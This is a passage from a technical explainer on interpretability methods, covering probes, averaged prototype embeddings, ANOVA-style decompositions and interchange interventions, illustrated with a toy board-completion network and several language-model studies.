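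Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all embeddings from one question on the same side of the split, because embeddings from the same chain of reasoning are similar. When they applied the probes to entirely different tasks, the average score fell to 0.663 and the second control's score fell to 0.518. Some of what the probes had learned was therefore shared between tasks, and hardly any of that was information about position.

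This kind of control would be useful for composites on the smaller board, where position is partly informative, but it matters less for root objects.

### Similarity between embeddings on the boards

Ferry and colleagues first compared embeddings without a probe. They recorded four stages in each of the network's three blocks: the attention output, the embedding after that output is added, the MLP output, and the embedding after that output is added. At most stages, the main differences were between background and object tokens and between hidden and visible tokens. They therefore analysed these groups separately so that the large differences would not obscure smaller ones.

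They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of visible object tokens, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some pairs had the same token but came from different objects, such as a 3 in the face and a 3 in the wheel. Others had different tokens from the same object, such as the face's eye and mouth. Same-token pairs start out identical, but at the stages where grouping by object was strongest, they had moved apart and the same-object pairs had moved together. The effect was strongest in what the third attention step adds to the embeddings. By the end of the network, the embeddings had grouped by token again, as the final prediction requires.

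For this comparison, Ferry and colleagues used only the ten of the 64 numbers that carried the most information about the object. That choice makes similarity within objects easier to find, but tokens of the same object also converged when the comparison included all 64 numbers. The network thus changes the embeddings of visible tokens considerably, even though it could have output the correct answers for those tokens by leaving their embeddings unchanged.

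### Transfer between tokens and positions on the boards

Embeddings of the same object resemble each other, but the resemblance might come from several features at once. Probes test for the object specifically, and Ferry and colleagues used them in four transfer tests.

| The probe reads | Training embeddings | Test embeddings | Accuracy on the test embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of each fuzzy object | The other version | Perfect for what the second and third attention steps add |
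| Object | Visible tokens | Hidden tokens | Perfect at attention steps where embeddings converge |
| Object | All places within the object but one | The remaining place | Perfect just after the third attention step |
| Place within the object | All objects but one | The remaining object | Above 80% just after the third attention step |

The test on hidden squares is especially informative because they all start with the same embedding, so any information about the object in their later embeddings must have come from other squares. A probe trained only on visible squares could still decode the object from hidden ones, which means that the network encodes the object in the same form in both. Transfer improved through the layers, so the network needed some computation to develop this shared form.

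Holding out a place within the object tests token and position together. In an object with fixed tokens, removing the upper left corner from the training set also removes the token in that corner, unless the object contains it elsewhere. Let A be the object and B the place. For each place b, the probe for A learns from all embeddings with B ≠ b and then classifies those with B = b. Swapping A and B gives the test in the last row, where chance would be about 11%. The somewhat lower accuracy there suggests that the code for place varies a little from object to object. Ferry and colleagues call the analysis "far from being comprehensive", and it holds out places within objects, not areas of the board.

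None of the four tests shows what information an object's tokens share. If every token of the face attends to the whole face, each receives roughly the same mixture, with two parts of token 3, one of token 2 and one of token 5. A linear probe could recognise the face from those proportions at an eye, the mouth or a hidden square. The fuzzy objects don't rule this out, because only some of their tokens vary and the others could be enough to identify the object. The probes therefore show that "face" can be read from any of its tokens, but not that its representation is more than a token histogram.

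### Probes for composites

Ferry and colleagues also compared when root objects and composites become readable. They hid one root object on each board and used separate probes for visible and hidden tokens.

Probes applied to visible tokens could read the root object perfectly from the first attention step onward, but could never reliably read the composite. Probes applied to hidden tokens could read the composite from the second attention step onward. They could also read the root object, but only later than from visible tokens. The pattern was the same across several networks and datasets.

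Chance is too low a baseline for the composite probes. It is 20% with five composites, but knowing just one root object is enough to name the composite about half the time, because many root objects occur in only one or two composites. A probe on hidden tokens has to be right more than about half the time before its accuracy suggests that the network has combined several parts.

Ferry and colleagues note that the order in which the concepts appear fits the hierarchical hypothesis, since the parts are readable one attention step before the whole. The same order would also fit a flat network that needed two attention steps to gather enough tokens from across the board. Probing an unedited network can't distinguish between these explanations.

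### Readable information that the network may not use

A probe's accuracy can even be unrelated to how well a model performs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares how accurately probes recover syntax from various language models with how well those models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For nearly every grammatical phenomenon tested, including subject-verb agreement, probe accuracy did not predict model performance.

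Wang and colleagues found a similar divergence during training. They measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to changes along the directions a probe uses, then subtracted the sensitivity measured with a control probe. For parts of speech and named entities, the result peaked early in training and then declined, though it stayed above zero. Probe accuracy usually kept rising, so a concept can evidently become easier for a probe to detect while the model's predictions become less sensitive to it.

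On the boards, a probe could identify the object almost perfectly from the embeddings of visible tokens after the first attention step, but embeddings of the same object were most similar after the third. After the first step, the embeddings still contain the original tokens, and the two later attention steps could compute the object again. The probe's accuracy would therefore be the same even if the network never used the early representation. Finding out whether the network uses it requires replacing it and checking whether the prediction changes.

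## What averaging embeddings removes and what it leaves

An experimenter can test whether a network uses the concept "wheel" by replacing the embedding of a face token with that of a wheel token. But an embedding from one square of a wheel also encodes that square's token, which might change the prediction by itself. Ferry and colleagues therefore used a prototype, the average embedding of many wheel tokens, reasoning that averaging removes token identity and position. How well it does so depends on how often each token and each position appears in the average.

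### The terms in an embedding

Let h be the embedding of token t at position q in object o, recorded at some stage of the computation. We can write it as a sum:

h = μ + c(o) + τ(t) + π(q) + γ(o, t, q) + ε

μ is the mean of all embeddings at that stage. The concept term c(o) is what the object adds to this mean, regardless of the embedding's token and position. The token term τ(t) and the position term π(q) are defined in the same way. The interaction γ is whatever depends on a particular combination, such as a feature that token 3 has in a face but not in a wheel. The noise ε is everything else that varies between boards, such as the background.

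If every object occurred equally often with every token in every position, each term would be a difference between averages. For example, c(face) would be the mean of all face embeddings minus μ. The concept terms would then sum to zero across objects, as would the token terms across tokens and the position terms across positions.

Statisticians call this kind of decomposition an analysis of variance (ANOVA). It fits any set of embeddings, because the interaction and noise terms include whatever the simpler terms miss, but the size of that remainder differs between networks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured the interaction between source and current token in small transformers trained on sequences from several hidden sources. When the sources were biased dice, the interaction made up at most 1.3% of the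 variation between source-token combinations at every layer. When each source had its own rule for which symbol tends to follow which, the interaction stayed below 2% in the first three layers but reached 51% in the last.

The difference makes sense because the next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one, whereas the next symbol depends on both the rule and the current symbol. Hidden squares on the boards are like the second case, since the object and the place within it together determine the token. The simple terms therefore probably describe the embeddings better midway through the network than near its output.

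### What survives the average

Suppose an experimenter averages n embeddings of object o. A fraction f(t|o) of them have token t, and a fraction g(q|o) have position q. The prototype is then

p(o) = μ + c(o) + Σₜ f(t|o) τ(t) + Σ_q g(q|o) π(q) + mean interaction + mean noise

Averaging leaves the first two terms unchanged because they are the same in every embedding. If the noise is independent across embeddings and has standard deviation σ, averaging n embeddings reduces its standard deviation to σ/√n, which is a tenth of σ for 100 embeddings. Tokens on the same board share a background and a pattern of hidden squares, so their noise is not independent, and the number of boards is a safer choice for n than the number of tokens.

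The token term disappears if every token is equally common in the average, because the τ(t) then sum to zero. Comparing two prototypes requires less than that:

p(A) − p(B) = c(A) − c(B) + Σₜ [f(t|A) − f(t|B)] τ(t) + …

The token terms cancel here if A and B have the same token histogram, even an uneven one. The same condition applies to position.

A larger sample doesn't help with this, because the fractions stay the same. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proves that averaging n tokens that share a concept estimates that concept with an error of order 1/√n. But the proof assumes that everything else in the tokens averages out, which is not true if one object contains more 3s than another.

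On the boards, position meets the condition when root objects appear alone, because every object has one token in each of its nine places and all objects are equally likely to appear anywhere on the board. Boards with composites could violate the condition, because a root object that only ever forms the upper left part of a composite would have a prototype weighted towards that corner.

Tokens don't meet the condition. A root object's nine tokens are independent draws, and the average of nine draws has an expected squared length one ninth that of a single draw. The token term left in a prototype is therefore typically about a third as long as the one in an ordinary embedding, no matter how many boards the experimenter uses.

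In language models, token terms can be much larger than concept terms. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) decomposed the embeddings of words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. Across six models, and for both part of speech and grammatical role (subject or object), the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between embeddings. The class accounted for 1% to 3%, the interaction between word and class for 2% to 8%, and the rest depended on the context.

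The number of different words in an average matters more than the number of sentences. Suppose word identity accounts for 30% of the variation in embeddings and word class for 2%. If an experimenter compares the average of 15 randomly chosen nouns with the average of 15 unrelated verbs, the remaining variation from word identity is about as large as the variation from class (30/15 = 2), even with thousands of sentences per word. Houghton and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same words in both classes.

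They also corrected for noise, which makes a term look larger than it is. If v is the true term and e is the error in its estimate, ‖v + e‖² is on average ‖v‖² + ‖e‖². They split the data into halves, estimated the term in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates, (v + e₁)·(v + e₂). Because the two errors are independent, this equals ‖v‖² on average. The same method would show whether two prototypes differ by more than noise, but not whether the difference comes from the concept or the histogram.

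The size of the position term varies greatly between language models. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged embeddings at each position across thousands of texts. They measured the size of the position term relative to the embeddings, after subtracting μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged across layers, it was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, depending on the texts, but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. An average over words that tend to come early in a sentence would therefore carry much more positional information in GPT-2 than in Llama 2.

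### Two objects that differ only in their tokens

A prototype can appear to encode a concept even if the network does not represent it, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has three tokens, and each embedding contains only the token's identity, with (1, 0, 0) for token 1, (0, 1, 0) for token 2 and (0, 0, 1) for token 3. The concept, position, interaction and noise terms are zero. We then average the embeddings of two objects, each made of three tokens.

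| Objects | Prototype of A | Prototype of B |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 3) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| A = (1, 2, 3), B = (3, 1, 2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

In the first row, the prototypes are just the token histograms of A and B divided by three, so they differ even though the network represents neither object. In the second row, the histograms are equal, so the prototypes are too. If a real network gave these two objects different prototypes, the histograms could not explain the difference.

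Ferry and colleagues' root objects are like the first row, since their token counts almost always differ. Averaging removes information about which token a particular square holds, because every visible square of the object receives the same vector. But the prototype may still contain the object's token counts, and a flat network could use these to recognise a composite. The prototype replacement experiment therefore can't rule out a flat network that uses only token counts.

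The same problem can arise with text. Song and Zhong also averaged each text's embeddings over all its positions and found that the averages cluster by document or topic. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity of these averages was 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between clusters. But averaging over a text's positions also averages over its words, and texts on the same topic share vocabulary, so some of the clustering may come from word counts.

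Building objects with equal token histograms is the most thorough remedy because it also controls for token proportions, which attention may already have mixed into every embedding of an object. This mixture is the same for all of A's tokens, so it counts as part of c(A), and correcting for individual tokens won't remove it.

Even with equal histograms, prototypes can differ when the embeddings don't encode the object. Suppose each embedding encodes only the combination of its token and position, such as "3 on the left". A = (1, 2, 3) then averages to equal parts of "1 on the left", "2 in the middle" and "3 on the right". B = (3, 1, 2) averages to three other combinations, so the prototypes differ again. This happens with any set of objects with fixed tokens, because such an object is just a list of tokens and their positions.

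### Concepts that lie in the interactions

This problem can be avoided if the concept is a relation that any tokens can satisfy. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts about a conference scheduled between, say, January and March, the same length of time as between May and some other month. The model has to infer the two-month gap and add it to May. The prompts cover all combinations of the three given months.

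If an experimenter averages the embeddings of all prompts with a gap of two months, every month occurs equally often in each of the three places, so the terms for single months and their places cancel. Only what depends on the combination of the first two months remains. The average can therefore encode the gap without encoding any month.

Averaging over the wrong variable, however, removes information about the gap between the two months. If the experimenter keeps January as the first month and averages over all possible second months, every gap is equally common, so the average doesn't distinguish between them. In a decomposition by first and second month, the gap appears only in the interaction between the two.

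Llama-3.1-8B used this interaction. The correct month was among the model's three most likely answers for 85.4% of prompts. Removing the interaction from the last token's embedding lowered this accuracy most around layers 15 to 17. Replacing the whole embedding with just the mean and this interaction preserved the accuracy up to about layer 17. The interactions between the third month and each of the others also reflected the gaps between them, but removing those interactions had little effect.

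Averaging can also discard information about a concept that is encoded differently for each token. Houghton and colleagues removed from each word's embeddings the direction that separates nouns from verbs on average. They then trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest models of the two families, these probes were still 90% and 94% accurate, where chance is 50%. Because each word had its own probe, the remaining information may be encoded differently for each word. This matters for interventions because an edit that changes only the shared direction leaves the word-specific information in place, and later layers may use it to recover the original class.

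### Correcting prototypes when the histograms differ

With natural data, or with objects that already exist, an experimenter can't choose the histograms but can correct for them. A simple method is to subtract each token's mean embedding across all objects from every embedding of that token before averaging by object. In the example with A = (1, 1, 2) and B = (2, 3, 3), this leaves nothing, which is correct because the example contains no concept.

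But if the network does represent a concept, subtraction removes some of it too. Suppose the network adds a vector +a to every token of A and −a to every token of B. Token 1 occurs only in A, so its mean includes +a, and subtracting the mean removes the concept along with the token. The same happens to token 3, which occurs only in B. Only token 2 occurs in both, so +a and −a cancel in its mean, and subtracting that mean leaves them in place. The corrected prototypes are +a/3 and −a/3, a third of their true size.

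Fitting the object and token terms together avoids this loss. A least-squares fit of h ≈ μ + c(o) + τ(t) would recover the full difference of 2a by comparing token 2 in A with token 2 in B. The objects must share tokens, because otherwise the data could not separate the two terms. On the boards of Ferry and colleagues, two root objects share about four tokens on average. The fitted vector μ + c(o) may not resemble any embedding the network produces, which is a risk with any averaged vector.

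Another check is to train a linear probe to identify the token from ordinary embeddings, then apply it to the prototype. Since the probe is linear, its scores for an average are the average of its scores for the individual embeddings. If the prototype retains the token terms, the scores will follow the object's token counts. The probe's training data should exclude the object under test. Each object has a fixed set of tokens, so the probe might otherwise learn to predict them from the object's identity.

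*From Stories to Features* (2026) tests a similar worry about language models. It computes a concept's vector as the average embedding of stories about the concept minus the average for stories about its opposite. The words alone separated the two sets of stories almost perfectly, even without the 107 most common function words. Yet masking the most distinctive words left the vector's direction largely unchanged for most of the ten pairs tested. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't depend on a few distinctive words, but it could still reflect many small differences in vocabulary. Averaging over different names or translations of the same thing goes further, because it can change all the words at once.

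### Averages over sentences with the same syntax

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, averaged embeddings to isolate syntax in GPT-2. For each sentence of a story, they generated ten others with the same structure by replacing each word with one of the same part of speech and grammatical role. For example, "The cat is on the mat" and "This boat floats near the shore" have the same structure. They corrected the grammar automatically and kept the sentences whose parse trees were most similar to the original's. Then they averaged the ninth-layer embeddings word by word.

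If Ψ(w′) is the embedding for a generated sentence w′, their model is

Ψ(w′) = ψ + z(w′)

where ψ is the part that all sentences with this syntax share and z(w′) is the rest. If z averages to zero over these sentences, the law of large numbers implies that the average approaches ψ.

The averages stabilised at about eight sentences, but this is weak evidence that only syntax remains. The kth sentence moves the average by only 1/k of the distance between its embedding and the previous average, so the average stabilises even if z has a constant part that never cancels.

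A better test was to probe the averages, as described above for prototypes. Linear decoders could use the averages to predict a word's part of speech and the depth of the parse tree, but not the word's frequency, meaning category or standard word embedding. The decoders could predict all five from the original GPT-2 embeddings. The tests of meaning covered only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Words such as "the" have few substitutes with the same grammatical role, so their identity probably survives the averaging.

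Averaging also preserves position, because the generated sentences have the same length as the original and each word is averaged with words in the same place. Caucheteux and colleagues used brain scans of 345 people listening to stories to study which parts of GPT-2's embeddings predict brain activity. To control for sentence length, they used unrelated sentences of the same length, which predicted the activity less well.

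### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, applied averaging to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space. They embedded captions for every combination of an attribute and an object, such as "a blue bike" and "a green house". They then approximated each caption's embedding as

u(a, o) ≈ u₀ + u(a) + u(o)

where u₀ is the mean of all the captions. The vector for "green" is the average over all captions with "green", minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call such vectors ideal words, and prove that these averages give the closest possible approximation of this additive form. Because every attribute occurs with every object, the balance condition holds automatically.

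Averaging discards the interaction between concepts. The phrase "green house" can suggest a greenhouse, but averaging the embeddings of "green" phrases over several objects gives a vector that represents only the colour. When Trager and colleagues gave an image generator the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house", it produced houses that were green.

They also used ideal words to label photographs with an attribute and an object. On the dataset MIT-States, both labels were correct for 11.5% of the images with ideal words, 7.7% with embeddings of the full captions, and 10.0% with captions that named only the attribute or only the object. Ideal words required 360 vectors, while the full captions required 28,175. Discarding the interactions evidently helped on MIT-States, but on UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, accuracy was 10.8% with ideal words and 12.4% with full captions.

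### Concept and token subspaces

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, separate meaning from spelling without averaging. They start from two kinds of attention heads in Llama-2-7b. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. Each head has a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and the product OV determines what the head copies from an embedding. Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads,

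L = Σ OV

and multiply an embedding by L to bring out its meaning. They make a second matrix from the token heads in the same way.

Feucht and colleagues tested the concept and token matrices on analogies. If the embeddings encode the relation between capital and country consistently, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. This worked 80% of the time after they multiplied the embeddings by the concept matrix and 47% of the time with the original embeddings. For analogies between word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, they report about 80% with the token matrix and 30% without it.

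An experimenter can apply these matrices to a single embedding, so they don't need to balance histograms. But the matrices don't completely separate the two kinds of information. Neither matrix reduces the number of dimensions, although keeping only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 preserved accuracy. Analogies between singular and plural nouns also worked with both matrices. The concept matrix makes meaning more prominent, but an experimenter who needs a vector without token identity would still have to probe the result for tokens.

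## Swapping one object's representation for another's

To find out whether the network uses an object such as "face" when it fills in a hidden square, Ferry and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which take new values for the square's embedding from a run on a different board:

1. They make two boards that differ only in the object. One has object A where the other has object B, and the same square is hidden on both, for example the object's centre.
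2. They run the network on both boards and record the hidden square's embedding at one stage, which gives z_A and z_B.
3. They run the network again, pause it at that stage, and exchange the parts of z_A and z_B that they think encode the object.
4. They let the network finish and read the probability it gives each token.

Let t_A and t_B be the correct tokens for the hidden square on the two boards, and let z_A* and z_B* be the edited versions of z_A and z_B. If the exchanged parts represent the object and the network uses them, P(t_B | z_A*) and P(t_A | z_B*) should both be close to 1.

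A swap is more informative than a deletion because almost any damage to an embedding can make the prediction worse, but there is no reason to expect random damage to favour t_B over the other tokens.

### Origin in causal abstraction

The method comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the vector at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean the network doesn't use the vector, and an output of 15 would suggest the vector carries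 z as well. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two give the same output under this swap for every pair of inputs.

Unlike a probe, this test can succeed only if the network uses the location. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT was 88% accurate and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network, an LSTM, was 46% accurate and showed no such structure.

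A later paper, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), calls the input that the network processes the base and the input that supplies the new values the source. It defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In its main example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Exactly one pair matches in each, so both answers are "false". But if the network computes whether each pair matches, copying its result for the second pair from the source to the base makes both pairs count as matching, and the answer becomes "true". This answer can't have been copied from the source, because the source's own answer was "false".

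For the boards, the hypothetical algorithm has two variables, the object and the hidden square's place within it, and uses both to look up the token. Swapping in another object while keeping the place should produce that object's token at that place. Unlike in the example with shapes, this token is also the source board's own answer, so the swap might have copied the token rather than the object.

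### Measuring the effect of a swap

Ferry and colleagues used a linear probe to choose which of an embedding's 64 numbers, or units, to exchange. They trained the probe to distinguish tokens of A from tokens of B and ranked the units by the absolute value of their weights. They then exchanged the top n units for increasing values of n and recorded P(t_B | z_A*). For comparison, they also exchanged random sets of n units and averaged the results.

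Their measure of the effect, Δ, is the signed area between the two curves:

Δ = Σₙ [P_chosen(n) − P_random(n)]

In two examples from just after the third attention step, exchanging the top 10 to 20 units was enough to make the network predict B's token. With randomly chosen units, it took about 40 on average. If one curve jumped straight from 0 to 1 at 15 units and the other at 40, Δ would be 25.

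Swapping random units also works once enough of them are swapped, because after the third attention step the hidden square can receive no more information from the rest of the board. Its prediction then depends only on its own embedding and on its row in the table of positions, which is the same on both boards. Swapping all 64 units of the embedding must therefore produce exactly the other board's prediction, whatever the units encode. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls such a location a complete cut and proves that replacing everything there has the same effect as replacing the whole input, so a successful swap of the whole embedding at this stage is no evidence about objects. The evidence is that far fewer units need to be swapped when they are chosen for encoding the object than when they are chosen at random.

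A Δ near zero is harder to interpret. It may mean that no swap works at that stage, or that information about the object is spread so evenly over the units that swapping the chosen ones works no better than swapping random ones.

Ferry and colleagues repeated the measurement for many hidden tokens and pairs of objects at 12 stages. The effect was strongest in the output of the third attention step and in the embeddings just after that output is added to them. Embeddings of the same object are also most similar around this point. The effect was weaker at the end of the last block, just before the network makes its prediction. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the network uses the object only temporarily, to work out the token.

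### Removing the other object's token from the swap

If z_B already encodes t_B, the swap may insert the answer directly. Choosing units that encode the object doesn't prevent this, because the same units may also encode the token.

Ferry and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps with values from B's prototype. The effect became slightly smaller, but the conclusion remained the same. The prototype may still contain B's token counts, but these don't specify which token belongs in the hidden square. To predict t_B, the network has to combine what it received about B with the place of the hidden square. (The text of the paper describes the prototype results as dotted orange curves. According to the figure's own caption, the prototype curves are green, and dotted lines stand for edits to whole objects.)

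Another experiment swapped token identity directly, with units ranked by how well they encode the token. This swap had little effect around the third attention step and became critical only after the last MLP. If the earlier swaps had worked by transferring the token, this one should have worked at least as well at the same stage.

The algorithm has a second variable, the place within the object, and Ferry and colleagues edited that too. They replaced the values of the units that encode a token's place with those from a prototype for another place, averaged over the tokens there. The edits had strong effects at the end of the second block and just after the third attention step. At that later stage, the hidden square's embedding therefore contains both an object and a place that the network uses. The last MLP probably combines them into a token, since token identity starts to matter right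 after it.

Experimenters can also avoid the problem without averaging if they take the new values from a context in which the token is the same. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts in which the rules of a game give a familiar word the opposite meaning, along with neutral prompts of the same length. The word that the rules give as the new meaning is identical in both prompts, so copying its embedding from one to the other changes the information from the surrounding context but not which word it is.

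Another option is to design the swap so that transferring only the concept should produce a different output from transferring the whole token. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026), a network tracks the largest number in a sequence. The experimenters replace a new maximum with a smaller decoy, then restore either the whole embedding of the original number or only the part that encodes its rank. Restoring the whole embedding should make the network output the original number, while restoring only the rank should make it treat the decoy as the maximum and output that instead.

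### Why edits to a single token fail early in the network

Probes can identify the object from visible tokens almost perfectly after the first attention step, but swaps in a single embedding had little effect that early. The model may not use this early information, or later attention steps may undo the edit. If the experimenter changes "face" to "wheel" in one embedding after the first attention step, the face's other tokens still encode "face", and the edited token can receive that information again in the two remaining attention steps.

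Ferry and colleagues tested this by editing all of the object's tokens at once. After the third attention step, this worked no better than editing the hidden token alone, as expected, since tokens can no longer exchange information. At earlier stages, editing all the tokens had a considerably larger effect than editing just the hidden one. The model therefore uses the early representations, and an experimenter who edited only single tokens would have missed them.

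Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a single position in the middle of a network as a partial cut, because the output also depends on other positions. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the embedding of either word at layer 2 of a small language model changes the output about half as much as replacing the whole layer.

One weakness of whole-object edits is that replacing all of the object's token embeddings at an early stage comes close to giving the network the other board, since the two boards differ only in those tokens. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* makes the same point about replacing both of the words that differ between its prompts. Prototypes help because every token of the object receives values from the same average, which doesn't preserve the arrangement of B's tokens. The early gain would therefore be more convincing if it also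 occurred with prototypes, but the text of Ferry and colleagues' paper doesn't report the gain separately for the two kinds of replacement.

Sometimes an early swap fails simply because the information has not yet reached the swapped position. All hidden squares start with the same embedding, so exchanging two of them at the input changes nothing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), swaps at layers 0 to 2, at the position where a language model makes its prediction, never produced the source's answer in any of five models.

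### Is it self-repair?

Ferry and colleagues call the recovery from single-token edits "self-healing", by analogy with self-repair in language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair after disabling one attention head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the model's final score for the correct word and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If the head's contribution falls by 2 points but the final score falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up 1.5 points.

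Recent work on language models suggests that apparent compensation for damage may be existing opposition to a signal that weakens along with it. This is simpler than the explanation the name implies, in which the network detects damage and responds. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two main neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in these neurons by varying amounts and measured how the contributions of later components changed. If a component switched on only in response to damage, its contribution would stay constant until the signal fell below some threshold. For 68 of 81 components, a straight line fitted the change instead, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons even in the unedited model. Weakening the main neurons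 also weakened this opposition.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar without any edits. In five of seven language model families, each layer's output tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two.

The third attention step gathers information from the object's other tokens on every run, edited or not, so recovery on the boards doesn't require a special repair mechanism either. The whole-object edits are evidence that several tokens hold copies of the same information, but not that the network detects errors.

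### Editing along a single direction

A network may encode the difference between "face" and "wheel" along a direction that involves many units, rather than in particular units. Suppose an embedding has two units, and the wheel's embedding is larger than the face's by 2 in both. The difference then lies along the diagonal, and swapping one unit's value transfers only half of it. In a 64-unit embedding, swapping individual units can therefore make a single direction look like a representation spread over dozens of units.

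Ferry and colleagues therefore constructed new axes for each pair of objects:

1. They train a linear classifier to separate A's embeddings from B's and take its weight vector w as the first axis.
2. They remove everything the embeddings contain along w, which leaves one dimension fewer. This is called projecting onto the null space of w.
3. They train a new classifier on what remains, take its weight vector as the next axis, and repeat until they have a full set.

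If w has length 1, exchanging the coordinate along the first axis gives

z_A* = z_A + [w·(z_B − z_A)] w

and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged.

When the network could be made to predict B's token, exchanging a single coordinate was often enough to raise the token's probability to at least 0.5. With the original units, it took 18 exchanges on average. This comparison includes only cases where both methods succeeded with fewer than 30 exchanges, so it leaves out objects that were hard to swap with either method. A narrower edit is also less likely to change other information in the embedding. Ferry and colleagues later relied on this when they edited the parts of composites.

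Their axes come from classifiers given only embeddings. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), instead learns directions that produce the intended output when exchanged. This can find representations that a probe would miss, but it can also make the network appear to do more than it does. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, exchanging the learned directions typically scored two to three times as high as exchanging the whole embedding.

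Swapping part of an embedding can affect the output more than swapping all of it. Let Δz be the difference between two embeddings and g the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding. For small changes, swapping the whole embedding changes the output by g·Δz, and swapping only the component along a unit vector d changes it by (g·d)(d·Δz). If Δz = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), the embeddings differ only in the first number, which does not affect the output, so swapping the whole embedding has no effect. But swapping the component along d = (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1/2, because it also changes the second number, which was the same in both embeddings.

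Training that rewards larger effects favours such combinations. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of swapping the whole embedding, most of the excess disappeared. A probe's training ignores the effect on the output, so the one-direction swaps on the boards are less suspect. But a probe's direction might still happen to influence an unrelated output, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features*.

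Their own experiments show that a successful swap can be misleading. They trained an edit on a language model so that changing the gender of a sentence's subject would change the verb from singular to plural, a rule that English doesn't have. The edit worked because it linked a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to another that controls the verb. Their edits can also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, which makes them slightly more flexible than the rotations normally used in distributed alignment search. With no limits on flexibility, the test becomes meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, some non-linear change of coordinates will match a network to any algorithm, and finds such matches even for networks that can't do the task.

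After a successful swap, deleting what was exchanged can test whether the network needs it. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings that seemed to encode whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Exchanging values there changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting this part only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need it for addition. The equivalent test on the boards would be to remove the component along w from all of the face's tokens and see whether the network can still fill in the nose. If it can, either the network doesn't normally use that direction to recognise the face, or it has another copy of the information elsewhere.

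## Testing whether wholes are built from parts with right and wrong prototypes

Swapping "face" for "wheel" in a hidden square tests whether the network uses a part. To test whether the network builds "person" from its parts, Ferry and colleagues edited the parts and checked whether "person" still formed. They tested whether the parts are sufficient for the whole and whether they are necessary. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Here, the components are the part concepts in the visible squares, and the behaviour is the formation of the composite concept in the hidden squares.

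### Keeping the parts and erasing the tokens

The sufficiency test uses boards with one composite, one of whose four parts is completely hidden. This leaves 27 object tokens visible and hides nine. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the unedited network and train a linear probe to identify the composite from the output of the second attention step, the earliest stage at which it is readable.
2. Run the network again and pause it one stage earlier. Replace the embedding of every visible object token with the prototype of its object, so that all nine squares of the torso hold the same vector.
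3. Let the second attention step run on the edited embeddings, and apply the probe from step 1 without retraining it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the prototypes of wrong objects.

Ferry and colleagues don't name the stage of the edit, but in their list of stages, the output of the first block comes right before the second attention output. The edit therefore comes just before the attention step that makes "person" readable in the hidden squares.

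Keeping the original probe matters because a probe retrained on the edited runs could probably learn to distinguish the composites using any set of distinct vectors, even ones that meant nothing to the network. The original probe succeeds only if the edited network produces "person" in its usual form.

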